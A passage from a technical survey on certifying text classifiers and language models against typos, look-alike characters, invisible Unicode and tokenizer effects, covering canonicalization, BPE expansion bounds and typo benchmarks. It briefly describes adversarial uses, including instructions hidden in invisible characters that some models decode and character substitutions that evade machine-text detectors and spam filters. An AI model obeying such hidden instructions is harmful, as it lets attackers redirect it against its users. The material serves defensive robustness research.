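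Such attacks can also change far more characters than any certified edit radius covers. In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026), a RoBERTa model that detects machine-written text caught every sample before the attack, but only 59% after the attacker replaced a fifth of the characters, about 60 per text. Replacing more characters made no further difference.

Large language models handle these characters better. *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations* (2025) reports "seemingly surprising robustness" even when invisible characters separate the visible ones. According to *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026), popular models recognise many look-alikes and recover the intended character, but an attacker can find others, such as a variant of the digit 7, that people read easily and most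 of the models do not. Neither these findings nor the statistical certificates for random noise in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues, 2026) provide a guarantee for every string in a class.

A model's ability to read invisible characters can itself be a weakness. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026) finds that some frontier models decode instructions that an attacker has hidden in such characters. Removing ignorable code points before the text reaches the model deletes these instructions, whether or not the model could decode them.

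### What the guarantee misses

The guarantee is exact for the strings that c merges, but the table determines whether these include all strings that look the same to a reader. The Unicode Consortium says that confusability "cannot be an exact science" because it varies with the font and the reader, and the Consortium is still collecting pairs. The table also lists only single characters, so it misses sequences that look the same but are made of characters that look different. For example, the Tamil word "shri" has two spellings that begin with different letters but look identical on some very common platforms.

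The procedure doesn't cover deletion controls such as backspace, which is not an ignorable code point, so developers have to handle them separately. The table also doesn't cover visible substitutions, such as "@" for "a".

Normalization has been stable since Unicode 4.1, so a string whose characters all exist in two versions has the same normalized form in both. The confusables table has no such guarantee, and a new version may give a character a different prototype. Updating the table therefore changes c and possibly the classifier's predictions. It is safer to keep the version used in training and to retest the classifier before switching. But never updating isn't a good policy either, because an old table doesn't cover look-alikes that the Consortium has added since.

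An attacker can also combine look-alikes with real typos. If c maps each character to a single character or deletes it, one edit to the text causes at most one edit to c(x). An edit-distance certificate for c(x) at radius r then covers r typos together with any number of look-alikes and invisible characters. The guarantee is weaker for the full skeleton, because some prototypes are longer than one character. For example, the prototype of "m" is "rn", so replacing an "x" with an "m" in the text causes two edits in the skeleton.

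### What canonicalization damages

Skeletons are poor input for an ordinary language model because they also change normal text. The letter "m" becomes "rn", capital "I" and the digit 1 both become "l", and zero becomes a capital "O", so the skeleton of "I am 10" is "l arn lO". The proof still holds, but a model trained on normal text will do worse on such strings. The Consortium designed skeletons for comparing identifiers, such as domain names and usernames, and warns that they "should definitely not be used as a 'normalization'". The project that paultendo describes drops the rule for "m" to reduce false matches.

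For English text, one remedy is to leave the characters on an English keyboard unchanged and map only foreign look-alikes to them. This keeps the text readable and protects against Cyrillic letters, but it no longer protects against swaps between keyboard characters, such as "paypaI" (with a capital "i") for "paypal".

Canonicalization is harder when text comes in several scripts. The Russian word "сор", meaning litter, is spelled with letters that look like "c", "o" and "p", so it has the same skeleton as the English "cop". Converting every word to its skeleton would also turn most Russian words into a mixture of Latin and Cyrillic letters. A developer could instead convert only words that mix scripts, which leaves "сор" intact and still repairs a "paypal" that contains one Cyrillic letter. But this rule would miss an attacker's "scope" written entirely in Cyrillic letters, and it would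 alter names that mix scripts on purpose, such as "Toys-Я-Us".

Removing invisible characters is harmless in English but not in every language. A zero-width non-joiner stops two letters from connecting, which can change the meaning in Persian. One string of Persian letters means "names of" without it and "a letter" with it. The Malayalam word for "eyewitness" is misspelled without its non-joiner, and the Sinhala name of Sri Lanka looks wrong without its zero-width joiner. Many emoji also depend on joiners. A family emoji can be a sequence of people linked by joiners, and without them the people appear separately. The loss may not matter much for a spam filter, but it would for a translation system.

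The Consortium's rules keep joiners only where they usually affect the appearance, namely between letters that would otherwise connect and after the sign that suppresses a vowel in many Indian scripts. English words never meet these conditions, so the guarantee for English stays complete. In Tamil, however, most of the sequences the rules permit look the same with and without the joiner, so an attacker could still use them. Emoji need a separate exception.

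Compatibility normalization can change numbers. NFKC turns 2⁵ into 25, and 1¼ into 11⁄4, which reads as eleven quarters. The Unicode Consortium says that NFKC and NFKD "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text". NFC is much safer, because it merges only strings that should look and behave the same.

In source code, replacing even one character can change what a program does. The variable "l" and the number 1 have the same skeleton, so "x = l" and "x = 1" would become the same line. It makes more sense to leave the code unchanged and use skeletons as the Consortium intended, to compare names and warn the programmer when two different ones look alike.

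## What subword tokenizers do to a guarantee about characters

Canonicalization and robust encodings act on text before a language model's tokenizer splits it into tokens, the pieces in its vocabulary. Interval and Lipschitz bounds apply inside the model, where the text is a list of tokens. A guarantee about that list helps against typos only if we know how many tokens one typo can change.

### One typo, several tokens

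Most current large language models use byte-pair encoding, or BPE. Jiang and Gong (2026), in *Incremental BPE Tokenization*, name GPT-5 and Qwen-3 as examples, while BERT uses WordPiece instead. To build a BPE tokenizer, a developer starts with single characters or bytes and repeatedly merges the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often in the training text. The merges become a list of rules, ordered from earliest to latest.

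*Formalizing BPE Tokenization* (Berglund and van der Merwe, 2023) defines how a tokenizer applies such a list to a new text. The tokenizer splits the text into single characters, finds the highest rule on the list that fits anywhere, and applies it at the leftmost place where it fits. It repeats this until no rule fits.

Suppose, for illustration, that the list has four rules:

1. a + n → an
2. r + an → ran
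3. g + ran → gran
4. gran + t → grant

The word "grant" starts as g, r, a, n, t. The rules apply in order and leave one token. The table shows what happens to some typos, where a token edit is the insertion, deletion or substitution of one token:

| Text | Tokens | Token edits from "grant" |
|---|---|---|
| grant | grant | 0 |
| granf | gran, f | 2 |
| gant | g, an, t | 3 |
| grsnt | g, r, s, n, t | 5 |
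| graxnt | g, r, a, x, n, t | 6 |

The damage depends on which merge the typo blocks. "Granf" blocks only the last merge, while "Grsnt" blocks the first, which every later merge depends on.

Real tokenizers have tens of thousands of rules, so some of the fragments would usually merge in other ways. For example, according to Berglund and van der Merwe, GPT-2's tokenizer splits the fairly uncommon word "vessel" into "ves" and "sel" rather than six separate letters.

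### From token edits to character edits

Let T(x) be the list of tokens for a text x. Call the most token edits that one character edit can cause the tokenizer's expansion:

E = max d(T(x), T(x')) over all x and x' that are one character edit apart

where d is the Levenshtein distance between lists of tokens. An attack with r character edits then causes at most rE token edits, so a certificate with radius R in tokens gives a radius of at least ⌊R/E⌋ in characters.

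The simplest tokenizer splits a text into words at its spaces, as Huang and colleagues do in *CERT-ED*. Its expansion is 2, by a derivation made here rather than taken from a paper. If a character edit doesn't involve a space, it changes, adds or removes one word, which is one word edit. Adding a space inside "cash" gives "ca sh", which takes two word edits, a substitution and an insertion. Removing the space from "free cash" also takes two, a substitution and a deletion. Replacing a letter with a space can likewise split one word into two, and replacing a space with a letter can join two words into one. No single character edit requires more than two word edits.

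A certified radius of r words therefore implies a radius of at least ⌊r/2⌋ characters. *CERT-ED* reports median radii of 2 words on AG-News, 6 on SpamAssassin and 8 on SatNews, which become at least 1, 3 and 4 characters. Only character edits that involve spaces count as two word edits, and the rest count as one. A radius of r words therefore covers any attack with s edits that involve spaces and t others if 2s + t ≤ r. For example, a radius of 6 words covers six mistyped letters, or two added spaces and two mistyped letters.

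This allows a rough comparison with the convolutional networks of Abad Rocamora and colleagues. At least half of the AG-News stories have a radius of 2 or more words under *CERT-ED*, and so a radius of at least one character. The smoothed classifier is right on 93.3% of stories, so at least 43% are both correct and certified. The Lipschitz method certified 38.80% at a distance of one character. Deleting whole words does at least as well against single typos as a method designed for characters, and is much more accurate on clean text. But its certificates hold only with high probability and take thousands of runs of the model.

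### How far a typo can spread in BPE

Different BPE rules can merge the same characters, so an edit can also change tokens far away from it. Berglund and van der Merwe give an example with three rules, in this order: c + ab, ab + c, and a + b. The text "abcabcabc" becomes abc, abc, abc. With one more "c" in front, each "ab" joins the "c" before it instead of the one after it, giving cab, cab, cab, c. The added "c" changes every token, however many times "abc" repeats, so this tokenizer has no finite expansion.

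The example depends on an odd order of rules, because the rule that creates "ab" comes after the two that use it. Training on a text collection produces the opposite order, since a token has to exist before it can take part in a merge. For rule lists in this order, Nidhögg (2026), in *The Left Ripple of Byte-Pair Encoding*, proves that a list of m rules has an expansion of at most

(m + 1)(m + 2)/2

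The proof compares the token lists of the two texts after each rule. At first they differ by one token in one place. Later they can differ in several places, with matching stretches between them. If there are c such places, the next rule can add at most c + 1 to the number of differing tokens. Only a rule that joins a token to a copy of itself can create another such place. With the rule l + l, for example, "llll" becomes ll, ll, while "lxlll" becomes l, x, ll, l. The lists share an "ll" and differ on both sides of it. If every rule adds a place, the total number of differing tokens is at most 1 + 2 + … + (m + 1), which equals the bound.

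For lists of m merge rules in which no rule joins a token to a copy of itself, Nidhögg proves a much smaller limit of 1 + ⌈3m/2⌉ token edits. For the four rules that build "grant", this limit is 7, close to the 6 token edits that "graxnt" causes.

GPT-2's tokenizer has 50,000 merge rules in the right order, so its expansion, the largest number of token edits that one character edit can cause, is finite. The general bound on it is 1.25 billion. Only 244 of the rules join two copies of the same token, and taking this into account lowers the bound to about 12.3 million, which is still too large to be useful for a certificate. No formula that uses only the number of rules, m, can improve much on the general bound, because Nidhögg constructs lists of rules for which one character edit causes about m²/10 token edits. A particular tokenizer's expansion may be far below this worst case.

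Berglund and van der Merwe prove that text added at the end can change the tokens in only a limited stretch before it. For GPT-2, their formula gives a limit of 6.4 million bytes. Nidhögg calculates the exact limit as 119 bytes, so any token with at least 119 bytes after it stays the same whatever comes next.

No such limit exists in the other direction. In the tokenizers of Llama 3 and several OpenAI models, the first rule joins two spaces, so adding a space in front of a long row of spaces shifts every later token boundary in the row. But if this were the only rule, the token list would only gain or lose a single-space token or swap one for a double-space token, so one token edit would be enough to account for the change.

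### The split into words

These results assume that the text is tokenized as one unbroken string. Many tokenizers instead split it into words or similar chunks first, then apply the rules within each chunk. Jiang and Gong report that newer language models increasingly do this, while earlier ones typically applied BPE to the unsplit text. GPT-2's tokenizer separates runs of letters, digits and other symbols, each with at most one leading space.

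When a tokenizer first splits text at spaces alone, an edit affects only the words it touches, and a word can't have more tokens than characters. One character edit can therefore cause at most one more token edit than the number of characters in those words, counting any space attached to them. This limit holds for any subword tokenizer that works on characters. It is far below 12.3 million, but still too large for most certificates. A single typo in an eight-letter word could require nine or ten token edits, so a radius of 6 tokens might not cover it.

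The split helps only if the chunks are short. Berglund and van der Merwe point out that Thai, Chinese and Japanese don't put spaces between words, and that programmers often remove unnecessary spaces from code to make files smaller. Jiang and Gong developed a faster BPE algorithm and suggest dropping splits that serve only to save time. Dropping them would also remove the main limit on how far a typo's effects can spread.

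A certificate for one text needs only the expansion around that text, which is often smaller than the worst case. For a single edit, a developer could find this expansion exactly by tokenizing every string one edit away. A news story has tens of thousands of such strings, but tokenizing them all takes much less time than running a large network on each.

### Which guarantees survive

If a guarantee holds for the text that the tokenizer receives, it still holds after tokenization. When two texts have the same robust encoding or canonical form, the tokenizer receives the same string and produces the same tokens, so the model gives the same answer. Jones and colleagues could therefore combine robust encodings with BERT and its subword tokenizer without weakening their guarantee.

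Randomized deletion also keeps its guarantee with a subword tokenizer, provided it deletes characters or words from the text itself. Its proof treats everything after the deletion, including the tokenizer, as one base classifier. If the developer deletes tokens instead, the certificate counts token edits, and dividing its radius by the expansion may give less than one character edit. With the four rules above, a radius of 6 tokens covers one typo, while a radius of 6 words covers at least three.

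Deleting tokens also creates lists that the tokenizer would never produce. If its only rule is to merge a + a, it splits "aba" into a, b, a. Deleting the middle token leaves a, a, but the tokenizer turns the text "aa" into a single token. Berglund and van der Merwe prove that cutting tokens off the beginning or end of a list never causes this problem, but deletion smoothing also removes tokens from the middle.

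Interval bounds don't carry over to subword tokenizers. They need a fixed number of positions, which is why the convex hull of single edits worked for substitutions but not for deletions. With a subword tokenizer, even a substitution can change the number of positions, as "granf" shows. The hull argument also combines two typos by adding their separate changes. This no longer works, because in "grsnf" the first typo has already split the token that the second would have changed.

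The LSTM certifier of Zhang and colleagues can handle changes in length, and in principle it could track the tokenizer's state as well as the network's. Berglund and van der Merwe show that BPE with properly ordered rules needs only a fixed amount of memory, however long the text, but that amount can be very large. A machine that Nidhögg built for just the first 32 of GPT-2's rules had 131,245 states.

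A Lipschitz bound can include the tokenizer as one more layer, because the expansion E is the tokenizer's Lipschitz constant in edit distance. But the constants multiply, so the certified radius shrinks by a factor of E. In the AG-News experiment of Abad Rocamora and colleagues, fewer than a fifth of the correct predictions had a radius of 2. If a network that reads tokens had similar margins, an expansion of 5 would leave almost no certificates. For a transformer, the product isn't finite, because ordinary self-attention has no global Lipschitz constant.

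### The same text in different tokens

A typo changes both the letters and the way the tokenizer splits them into tokens. In *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, Steger, Li and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of the split alone by leaving the text unchanged and giving the model a different list of tokens that spells it. For example, a vocabulary that contains "revolution" may also contain "re", "v", "ol" and "ution", as well as the single letters, so the word can be spelled with several lists of tokens. The tokenizer always produces the same list, so ordinary training gives a model little exposure to the others.

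Researchers trained a Llama model with about a billion parameters on questions about the letters inside words, such as how often a letter occurs. They then replaced the standard token sequence with a random choice among all the token sequences that spell the same text. Accuracy fell from 94.0% to 64.2%.

Training on varied tokenizations prevented most of this loss. Steger and colleagues compared several ways to vary them, and the table below shows two. StochasTok, an existing method, repeatedly picks a token and splits it into two smaller ones. It produces some token lists more often than others and can't produce some at all. Uniform-K, one of the methods Steger and colleagues devised, chooses evenly among all lists with a given number of splits.

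| Training | Splits per token in training | Standard tokens | Random tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard tokens only | 0 | 94.0% | 64.2% |
| StochasTok | 0.1 | 94.8% | 83.1% |
| StochasTok | 0.5 | 94.8% | 94.3% |
| Uniform-K | 0.1 | 93.8% | 89.0% |
| Uniform-K | 0.5 | 96.2% | 95.6% |

Accuracy on standard tokens hardly changed, and the method adds nothing to the running time after training.

The drop of 29.8 points probably overstates the problem for ordinary tasks, since questions about letters are unusually sensitive to how words are split into tokens. Steger and colleagues also tested a larger Llama model (8 billion parameters), putting ten solved examples in the prompt instead of training it. Random tokenization lowered its score by 13.6 points on the letter questions, but by only 1.9 to 7.4 points on six standard multiple-choice benchmarks.

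Searching for harmful tokens did much more damage than choosing tokens at random. It reduced the smaller model's accuracy from 94% to 6.1% after standard training, and to 69.6% after training with Uniform-K. These figures measure accuracy under this particular search, so a better search might lower them further. But an attacker who can only submit text can't use this method, because the tokenizer chooses the tokens.

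Steger and colleagues also prove a bound for a transformer with a single layer. For token lists within k token edits of the standard one, the largest change in the model's output is, on average over the inputs, at most

γ = √2 · ‖W‖ · (d/(d − 1))² · C₁C₂ · √k

Here W contains the weights that turn tokens into vectors, d is the length of those vectors, and C₁C₂ is proportional to a Lipschitz constant of the attention block. The theorem assumes that the vectors have limited size, which makes a finite constant possible.

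This bound covers only token lists that spell the same text, so it doesn't certify a model against typos, such as "granf" for "grant". It also limits an average, so the output could still change a great deal for some texts. The formula depends on training only through the weights, so the evidence that varied tokenizations help comes from the experiments.

Those experiments suggest a way to reduce the expansion. A model that works with any tokenization would also work on text split into single characters. If the developer always split it that way, one typo would change one token. The inputs would be several times as long, and accuracy might suffer, because single characters are the most extreme case of an unusual tokenization.

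### Models that read bytes

Byte-level models don't use a subword tokenizer. Their vocabulary is the 256 possible byte values. In UTF-8, the usual way to store Unicode text, an English letter takes one byte and other characters take up to four. The expansion is therefore at most 4, and it is 1 if the attacker uses only the characters on an English keyboard. Replacing a Latin "a" with its Cyrillic look-alike, for example, takes two byte edits.

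Khadangi (2026), in *Going Deeper With Memories*, compared five such models with about 100 million parameters each. One is an ordinary transformer. Another is Khadangi's own design, DeepMem, which does much of its work on a shortened version of the sequence. The test was HellaSwag, in which a model has to choose the right ending for a short description from four options. The table gives the accuracy of these two models under different kinds of noise:

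| Change to the text | Transformer | DeepMem |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8% | 30.3% |
| Characters deleted | 28.0% | 29.2% |
| Characters repeated | 27.5% | 28.6% |
| Letters spaced out | 25.9% | 26.9% |
| All capitals | 28.8% | 29.8% |
| Random capitals | 27.4% | 29.2% |

The drops in accuracy were small, but the models started not far above the 25% that guessing would give. Deleting characters removed about a fifth of DeepMem's advantage over guessing, and putting spaces between letters removed nearly two thirds. Khadangi's comparison includes no model with a subword tokenizer, so it can't show whether reading bytes made the models more robust. The noise was also random, and an attacker who chose the edits would probably do more damage.

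Reading bytes doesn't necessarily make a model easier to certify from the inside. Processing every byte at full resolution takes a lot of compute, so many of these models shorten the sequence internally, which can bring back the tokenizer's problem. The Byte Latent Transformer, another of the five, groups bytes into patches whose length depends on how predictable the text is, so a typo can move the boundaries. DeepMem joins neighbouring positions in fixed pairs seven times, which reduces 2,048 bytes to 16 positions. An extra byte at the start puts every later byte into a different pair, just as inserting "x" turns "te|am" into "xt|ea|m". One insertion can therefore change more positions in a longer text.

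Some networks that read bytes or characters directly have certificates, such as the byte-level malware detector of Huang and colleagues and the character-level networks of Abad Rocamora and colleagues. All of these are convolutional classifiers, not language models. Khadangi measured accuracy under noise, which does not guarantee anything about edits outside the test.

Randomized deletion would work with a byte-level language model without changing the proof. A radius of r bytes would cover r typos made with English keyboard characters, or ⌊r/4⌋ edits with any characters. The computation seems manageable. Khadangi's plain transformer processed about 147,000 bytes per second on a machine with four older data-centre GPUs. At that speed, 5,000 copies of a 250-character story with half its characters deleted would take about four seconds. Accuracy is the bigger obstacle, as it is whenever the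 method deletes single characters instead of words.

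## Whether typos still matter for large language models

Random typos did little harm to the byte-level models that Khadangi tested, and much larger models can read far more garbled text. One view is therefore that the problem has faded. The opposing view is that average accuracy under random noise is a poor guide to the worst case, that small classifiers still do much of the sorting and filtering around large models, and that rare failures matter in medicine and law. This disagreement affects whether certificates are worth having, because most of them reduce accuracy on clean text, require a lot of computation, or both.

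### Reading through heavy noise

*On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations* describes a way to stop students from pasting exam questions into a chatbot. The researchers put invisible Unicode characters after every letter, space and punctuation mark, then tested models on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems. The table gives accuracy with one, two or three invisible characters after each original character. "Reasoning" marks models that write out their thinking before they answer.

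| Model | Clean | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Reasoner (reasoning) | 94.4% | 88.5% | 80.0% | 70.6% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 96.3% | 82.2% | 61.0% | 32.8% |
| Qwen3-235B (reasoning) | 96.4% | 79.8% | 52.2% | 36.6% |
| Qwen3-30B (reasoning) | 95.6% | 57.5% | 7.0% | 2.2% |
| Qwen3-30B | 94.1% | 43.4% | 4.7% | 2.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 93.6% | 10.0% | 1.1% | 1.1% |

DeepSeek-Reasoner's score fell by only six points when half of its input characters were noise. Within a model family, larger models handled the noise better, but the Llama model failed almost completely despite its size.

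To cope with character edits, a model has to read words that arrive as single characters and ignore the noise between them. The researchers tested the first skill alone by giving models clean text with every character as a separate token. On GSM8K, Qwen3-32B fell from 95.6% to 93.0% and Llama-3.1-70B from 93.6% to 88.3%. Always splitting text this way would limit a typo to one token, and even without retraining, it would lower Qwen3-32B's GSM8K score by only 2.6 points.

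For the second skill, the researchers read the answers of Qwen3-30B without its reasoning mode. In 22% of its responses, the model first wrote a correct, clean copy of the problem. Accuracy was 93% for those responses, 28% when the copy contained mistakes, and 33% when the model wrote no copy. Problems that are easy to copy may also be easy to solve, but in a further test, adding one worked example of copying to the prompt raised accuracy from 43.4% to 78.8%, which suggests that copying itself helps.

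The model doesn't seem to produce the copy by a rule such as "skip every second character". It writes whole words at once, and it does worse on longer texts, where a rule would work just as well. Irrelevant background at the start of a problem barely affected accuracy on clean text, but with one invisible character after each visible one, the longest background cut accuracy from 43.4% to 5.2%. The researchers hypothesize that the network's layers gradually filter out the noise, and they found some attention heads that focus mainly on the real characters.

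Unlike typos, which can destroy information, invisible characters leave every original letter in order, so a program that removes ignorable characters restores the text exactly. The experiment included no deletions or substitutions. Visible noise was also harder to read. Inserting the letter "A" after every character reduced the accuracy of Qwen3-30B to 3.2%, because the tokenizer merged many of the extra letters with their neighbours.

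### Ordinary typos in everyday tasks

Tests with simulated typos also support the view that models cope with them. Joshi, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications*, gave health-related tasks to a GPT model, a Llama model and BlueBERT, a smaller medical model. They added typos at levels of 10%, 30% and 50%. Performance changed by less than 5% in 15 of 24 comparisons, and fell by more than that, but by less than half, in the other nine. Deleting whole words did more harm, cutting performance by more than half in four of 24 comparisons.

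Larger models are less affected by typos, as well as by invisible characters. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) covers small language models that make quick decisions. With typos in 20% of characters, far more than most people make, a model with 0.8 billion parameters changed 16.0% of its decisions, a related model with 4 billion changed 8.0%, and another with 9 billion changed 6.0%.

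In programming tasks, wording seems to matter more than spelling. In *Adversarial Attack Classification and Robustness Testing for Large Language Models for Code*, Liu, Foundjem and colleagues (2025) altered the task descriptions, comments and code given to CodeGen, InCoder, GPT-J, CodeLlama and Llama 3. Changes to whole words did the most harm and changes to sentences the least, while character edits gave mixed results. Llama 3, a general model, withstood some changes better than CodeLlama, which is specialised for code. These models are now old, but the ranking suggests that a guarantee against character edits would not cover the more harmful changes to words.

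### Typos in reasoning problems

The strongest recent evidence against this optimism comes from Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*. They chose 10% of the words in each question at random and damaged one character in each, either by replacing it with a neighbouring key or by swapping it with the letter beside it. The table gives average accuracy on GSM8K, HellaSwag and two other tests, BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) and PIQA (everyday physical common sense):

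| Model | Clean | Neighbouring key | Swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 90.8% | 81.5% | 85.8% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning on | 90.5% | 75.8% | 81.8% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 79.8% | 81.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.9% | 73.2% | 70.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 80.4% | 68.0% | 63.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6% | 55.0% | 53.9% |

When Zhu and colleagues damaged 30% of the words, the average accuracy of the four open models they studied fell from 74% to below 40%. Guessing would give roughly 31% on the same mix of tests. Adding filler words such as "um" made almost no difference, so longer text did not cause the drop.

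Some of the accuracy loss on GSM8K comes from typos that change the problem itself. When a swap hit a number, the four open models changed a right answer to a wrong one in 77% of cases. Zhu and colleagues point out that a damaged number is usually still a valid number. If "48 apples" becomes "84 apples", the problem has a different right answer, and a model that solves the new problem correctly is marked wrong. No certificate should cover such an edit. But the models also changed a right answer to a wrong one in 33% of cases when the swap left the numbers intact.

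The effect of a typo depends mostly on whether the damaged information appears elsewhere in the text. In a second experiment, Zhu and colleagues added irrelevant sentences to maths problems. Damaging those sentences lowered accuracy by 2.5 points, while damaging the relevant ones lowered it by 21.0.

They attribute the losses mainly to tokenization, since a typo breaks a word into unusual fragments that draw attention away from the rest of the question. This can't be the whole explanation, because character confusions typical of scanned documents broke words into more fragments than swaps did, yet Llama-3.3-70B solved 91% of the maths problems with scanning errors and 79% with swaps. Zhu and colleagues conclude that fragments do harm only when the model has rarely seen them. Damaged numbers may also account for some of the difference.

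Reasoning mode made GPT-5.4 more vulnerable to typos. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a long chain of reasoning carries an early misreading through more steps. The evidence is thin, because they tested the GPT models on only 100 questions from each collection. Under keyboard slips, the extra loss was 5.4 points, or about 22 of 400 answers. With reasoning off, the HellaSwag score rose by three points under swaps, which suggests how much chance affects these figures. In the experiment with invisible characters, the reasoning models did better than their non-reasoning counterparts. Both results may be right, since a model can use its reasoning to copy out letters that are still there, but not to recover letters that are gone.

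Correcting the text first did not reliably help. A spelling checker recovered 30% of the accuracy lost to keyboard slips on BoolQ but made results worse for swaps. When Zhu and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B to repair the text, accuracy on BoolQ fell from 73% to 13%, because the model rewrote passages that the questions depended on. They also built a detector that found most of the damaged words, but its repairs restored the right word only 67% to 70% of the time and produced no significant gain in any of eight tests.

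Other papers report similar results. In *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026), GPT-4o mini's score on a broad test of knowledge fell from 82.1% to 74.9% when 5% of words had a typo, and to 68.8% when 75% did. More than half of the drop had already occurred at 5%. *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) found that in Korean, which groups letters into syllable blocks, typos inside the blocks lowered accuracy more than missing spaces did, even for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and Qwen3-235B.

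Even given these numbers, a developer who worries only about accidental typos would do better with an unprotected large model than with a certified one, though the comparison is rough because the tasks differ. GPT-5.4 lost 5.0 to 9.3 points with every tenth word mistyped and its reasoning mode off, while robust encodings lowered BERT's accuracy by 10.1 points even on text without typos. Size also helps. For example, Llama-3.3-70B lost only about one point to keyboard slips on GSM8K and BoolQ, although swaps lowered its GSM8K score by 13 points.

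### Random typos and the worst typo

All these figures describe random typos, but an attacker doesn't choose edits at random. An SST-2 sentence can have up to 33,742 versions within one edit. If just ten of them change a model's answer, a random typo has about a 1 in 3,400 chance of producing one of the ten. A test that put one random typo into each of 1,000 such sentences would have about a three in four chance of finding no errors. An attacker who tried every edit could still change the answer for all 1,000.

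The Charmer attack (2024) searched for harmful typos and succeeded against Llama 2-Chat 7B. *Reasoning Robustness of LLMs to Adversarial Typographical Errors* (2024) extends this kind of search to reasoning. Its attack looks for typos that push a model towards replying that it can't answer the question, using only mistakes that people commonly make, such as hitting a neighbouring key or leaving out a letter. No one appears to have published a comparable search against the leading models of 2026, so their accuracy under the worst typo is unknown.

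This gap matters less when people ask questions for themselves, because they have no reason to look for the spelling that confuses the model most. It matters more when the writer gains from an error. A spammer, for example, needs to find only one version of a text that the content filter misjudges.

Such filters are often small models, because a large one costs more to run on every message. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested 41 models on sorting user requests by purpose, which a system might do before it passes a request on. Random typos lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by 1.3 points, while the other competitive models lost 6.9 to 26 points. A developer choosing by accuracy on clean text alone would have picked Qwen2-7B-Instruct, which scored highest at 71.8% but lost nearly nine times as much to typos as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.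 The test used 500 requests and one random set of typos, so the exact ranking could change.

Average accuracy can also understate how many answers typos change. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* reports that heavy typos lowered the 0.8-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 16 points on HANS, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, but changed 28% of its decisions. With two possible answers and 150 examples, this means about 33 answers went from right to wrong and nine from wrong to right. Those nine changes partly offset the drop in accuracy, but they don't show that the model is robust to typos.

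### Certificates for a whole population of texts

Zhou and colleagues offer a guarantee designed for random noise, which takes one run of the model per text. They use the margin ρ, the lead of the correct answer over its closest rival. Random typos shift this margin. Let μ be the average shift, which is negative if typos usually reduce the lead, and let ξ be an allowance for how widely the shifts vary. If

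ρ > −μ + ξ

then the model answers at least a share 1 − φ of the randomly altered copies correctly. Zhou and colleagues set φ, the failure ratio, to 10%.

One way to choose ξ is to use Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution. It implies that at most a tenth of the shifts lie more than 3.2 standard deviations from their average. Suppose, for example, that typos reduce the margin by 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.4. The margin must then be larger than 0.5 + 3.2 × 0.4, or about 1.8, so a text with a margin of 2.0 would receive a certificate.

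The population-level certificate extends this to texts that nobody has tested. Draw m examples at random and count the number s that pass. With probability at least 1 − ψ over the draw, the chance that the model correctly answers a new, randomly altered example is at least

(1 − φ) · max{0, s/m − √(ln(2/ψ) / 2m)}

The square root term accounts for chance in which examples were chosen. Zhou and colleagues set ψ to 5% and kept 30 examples per task for this step, so the formula subtracts 0.248 from the share that passed. Even if all 30 had passed, the guaranteed accuracy would be only 67.7%. With 1,000 examples, it could reach 86.1%.

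They tested three open models on classification tasks, with noise that combined keyboard typos, invisible characters and stray markup. They also tried a correction they call debiasing. Noise tends to push a model's scores in a consistent direction, so they estimated this push from examples and subtracted it. The table gives averages over the tasks:

| Model | Texts certified | After debiasing | Guaranteed population accuracy | After debiasing |
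|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.7% | 29.5% | 9.2% | 15.8% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 8.8% | 13.5% | 3.0% | 4.6% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 32.4% | 63.8% | 19.0% | 42.8% |

Debiasing recovered between half and two thirds of the accuracy lost to noise. It also reduced accuracy on clean text, by 16.4% of the original value for Llama, 12.8% for Olmo and 1.1% for Qwen.

The population bounds are very loose. Every model was at least 70% accurate on clean text, and Llama lost only about a fifth of its accuracy to noise, so its accuracy on noisy text was far above the guaranteed 15.8%. Ordinary testing gives a much better bound. If a model is right on 80% of 1,000 randomly altered examples, its accuracy on new ones is guaranteed to be at least 75.7%, with the same statistical allowance. Unlike testing, certificates for single texts identify which texts are safe. But computing one requires the clean text, and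 a deployed system may receive only the mistyped version.

These certificates also differ in kind from a guarantee that covers every edit to a given text:

| Guarantee | Which texts | Which edits |
|---|---|---|
| Edit-distance certificate | The certified text | All within the radius |
| Marginal guarantee of Zargarbashi and colleagues | An average over texts | All within the radius |
| Single-text certificate of Zhou and colleagues | The certified text | At least 90% of random ones |
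| Population certificate of Zhou and colleagues | An average over texts | An average over random ones |

A failure ratio of 10% can still leave an attacker many edits that fool the model. If the noise were a single random edit, with every version equally likely, an SST-2 sentence with 33,742 versions could be certified even though the model gets about 3,400 of them wrong. Zhou and colleagues make no claim about attackers, and for accidental typos, an average over random errors is the right thing to guarantee. Their certificates also rest on estimates of how far the noise moves the scores.

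### Medicine and law

Joshi and colleagues cite an estimate that about 14% of health-related searches contain typos. Older research found that large models handle typos well. In *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, Alkaeed (2026) cites a 2024 study in which GPT-4's clinical answers scored 0.84 for quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, after three character changes. *From Fuzzy Speech to Medical Insight* (2025) describes large models as better with slang and typos than earlier systems, though they can still misunderstand.

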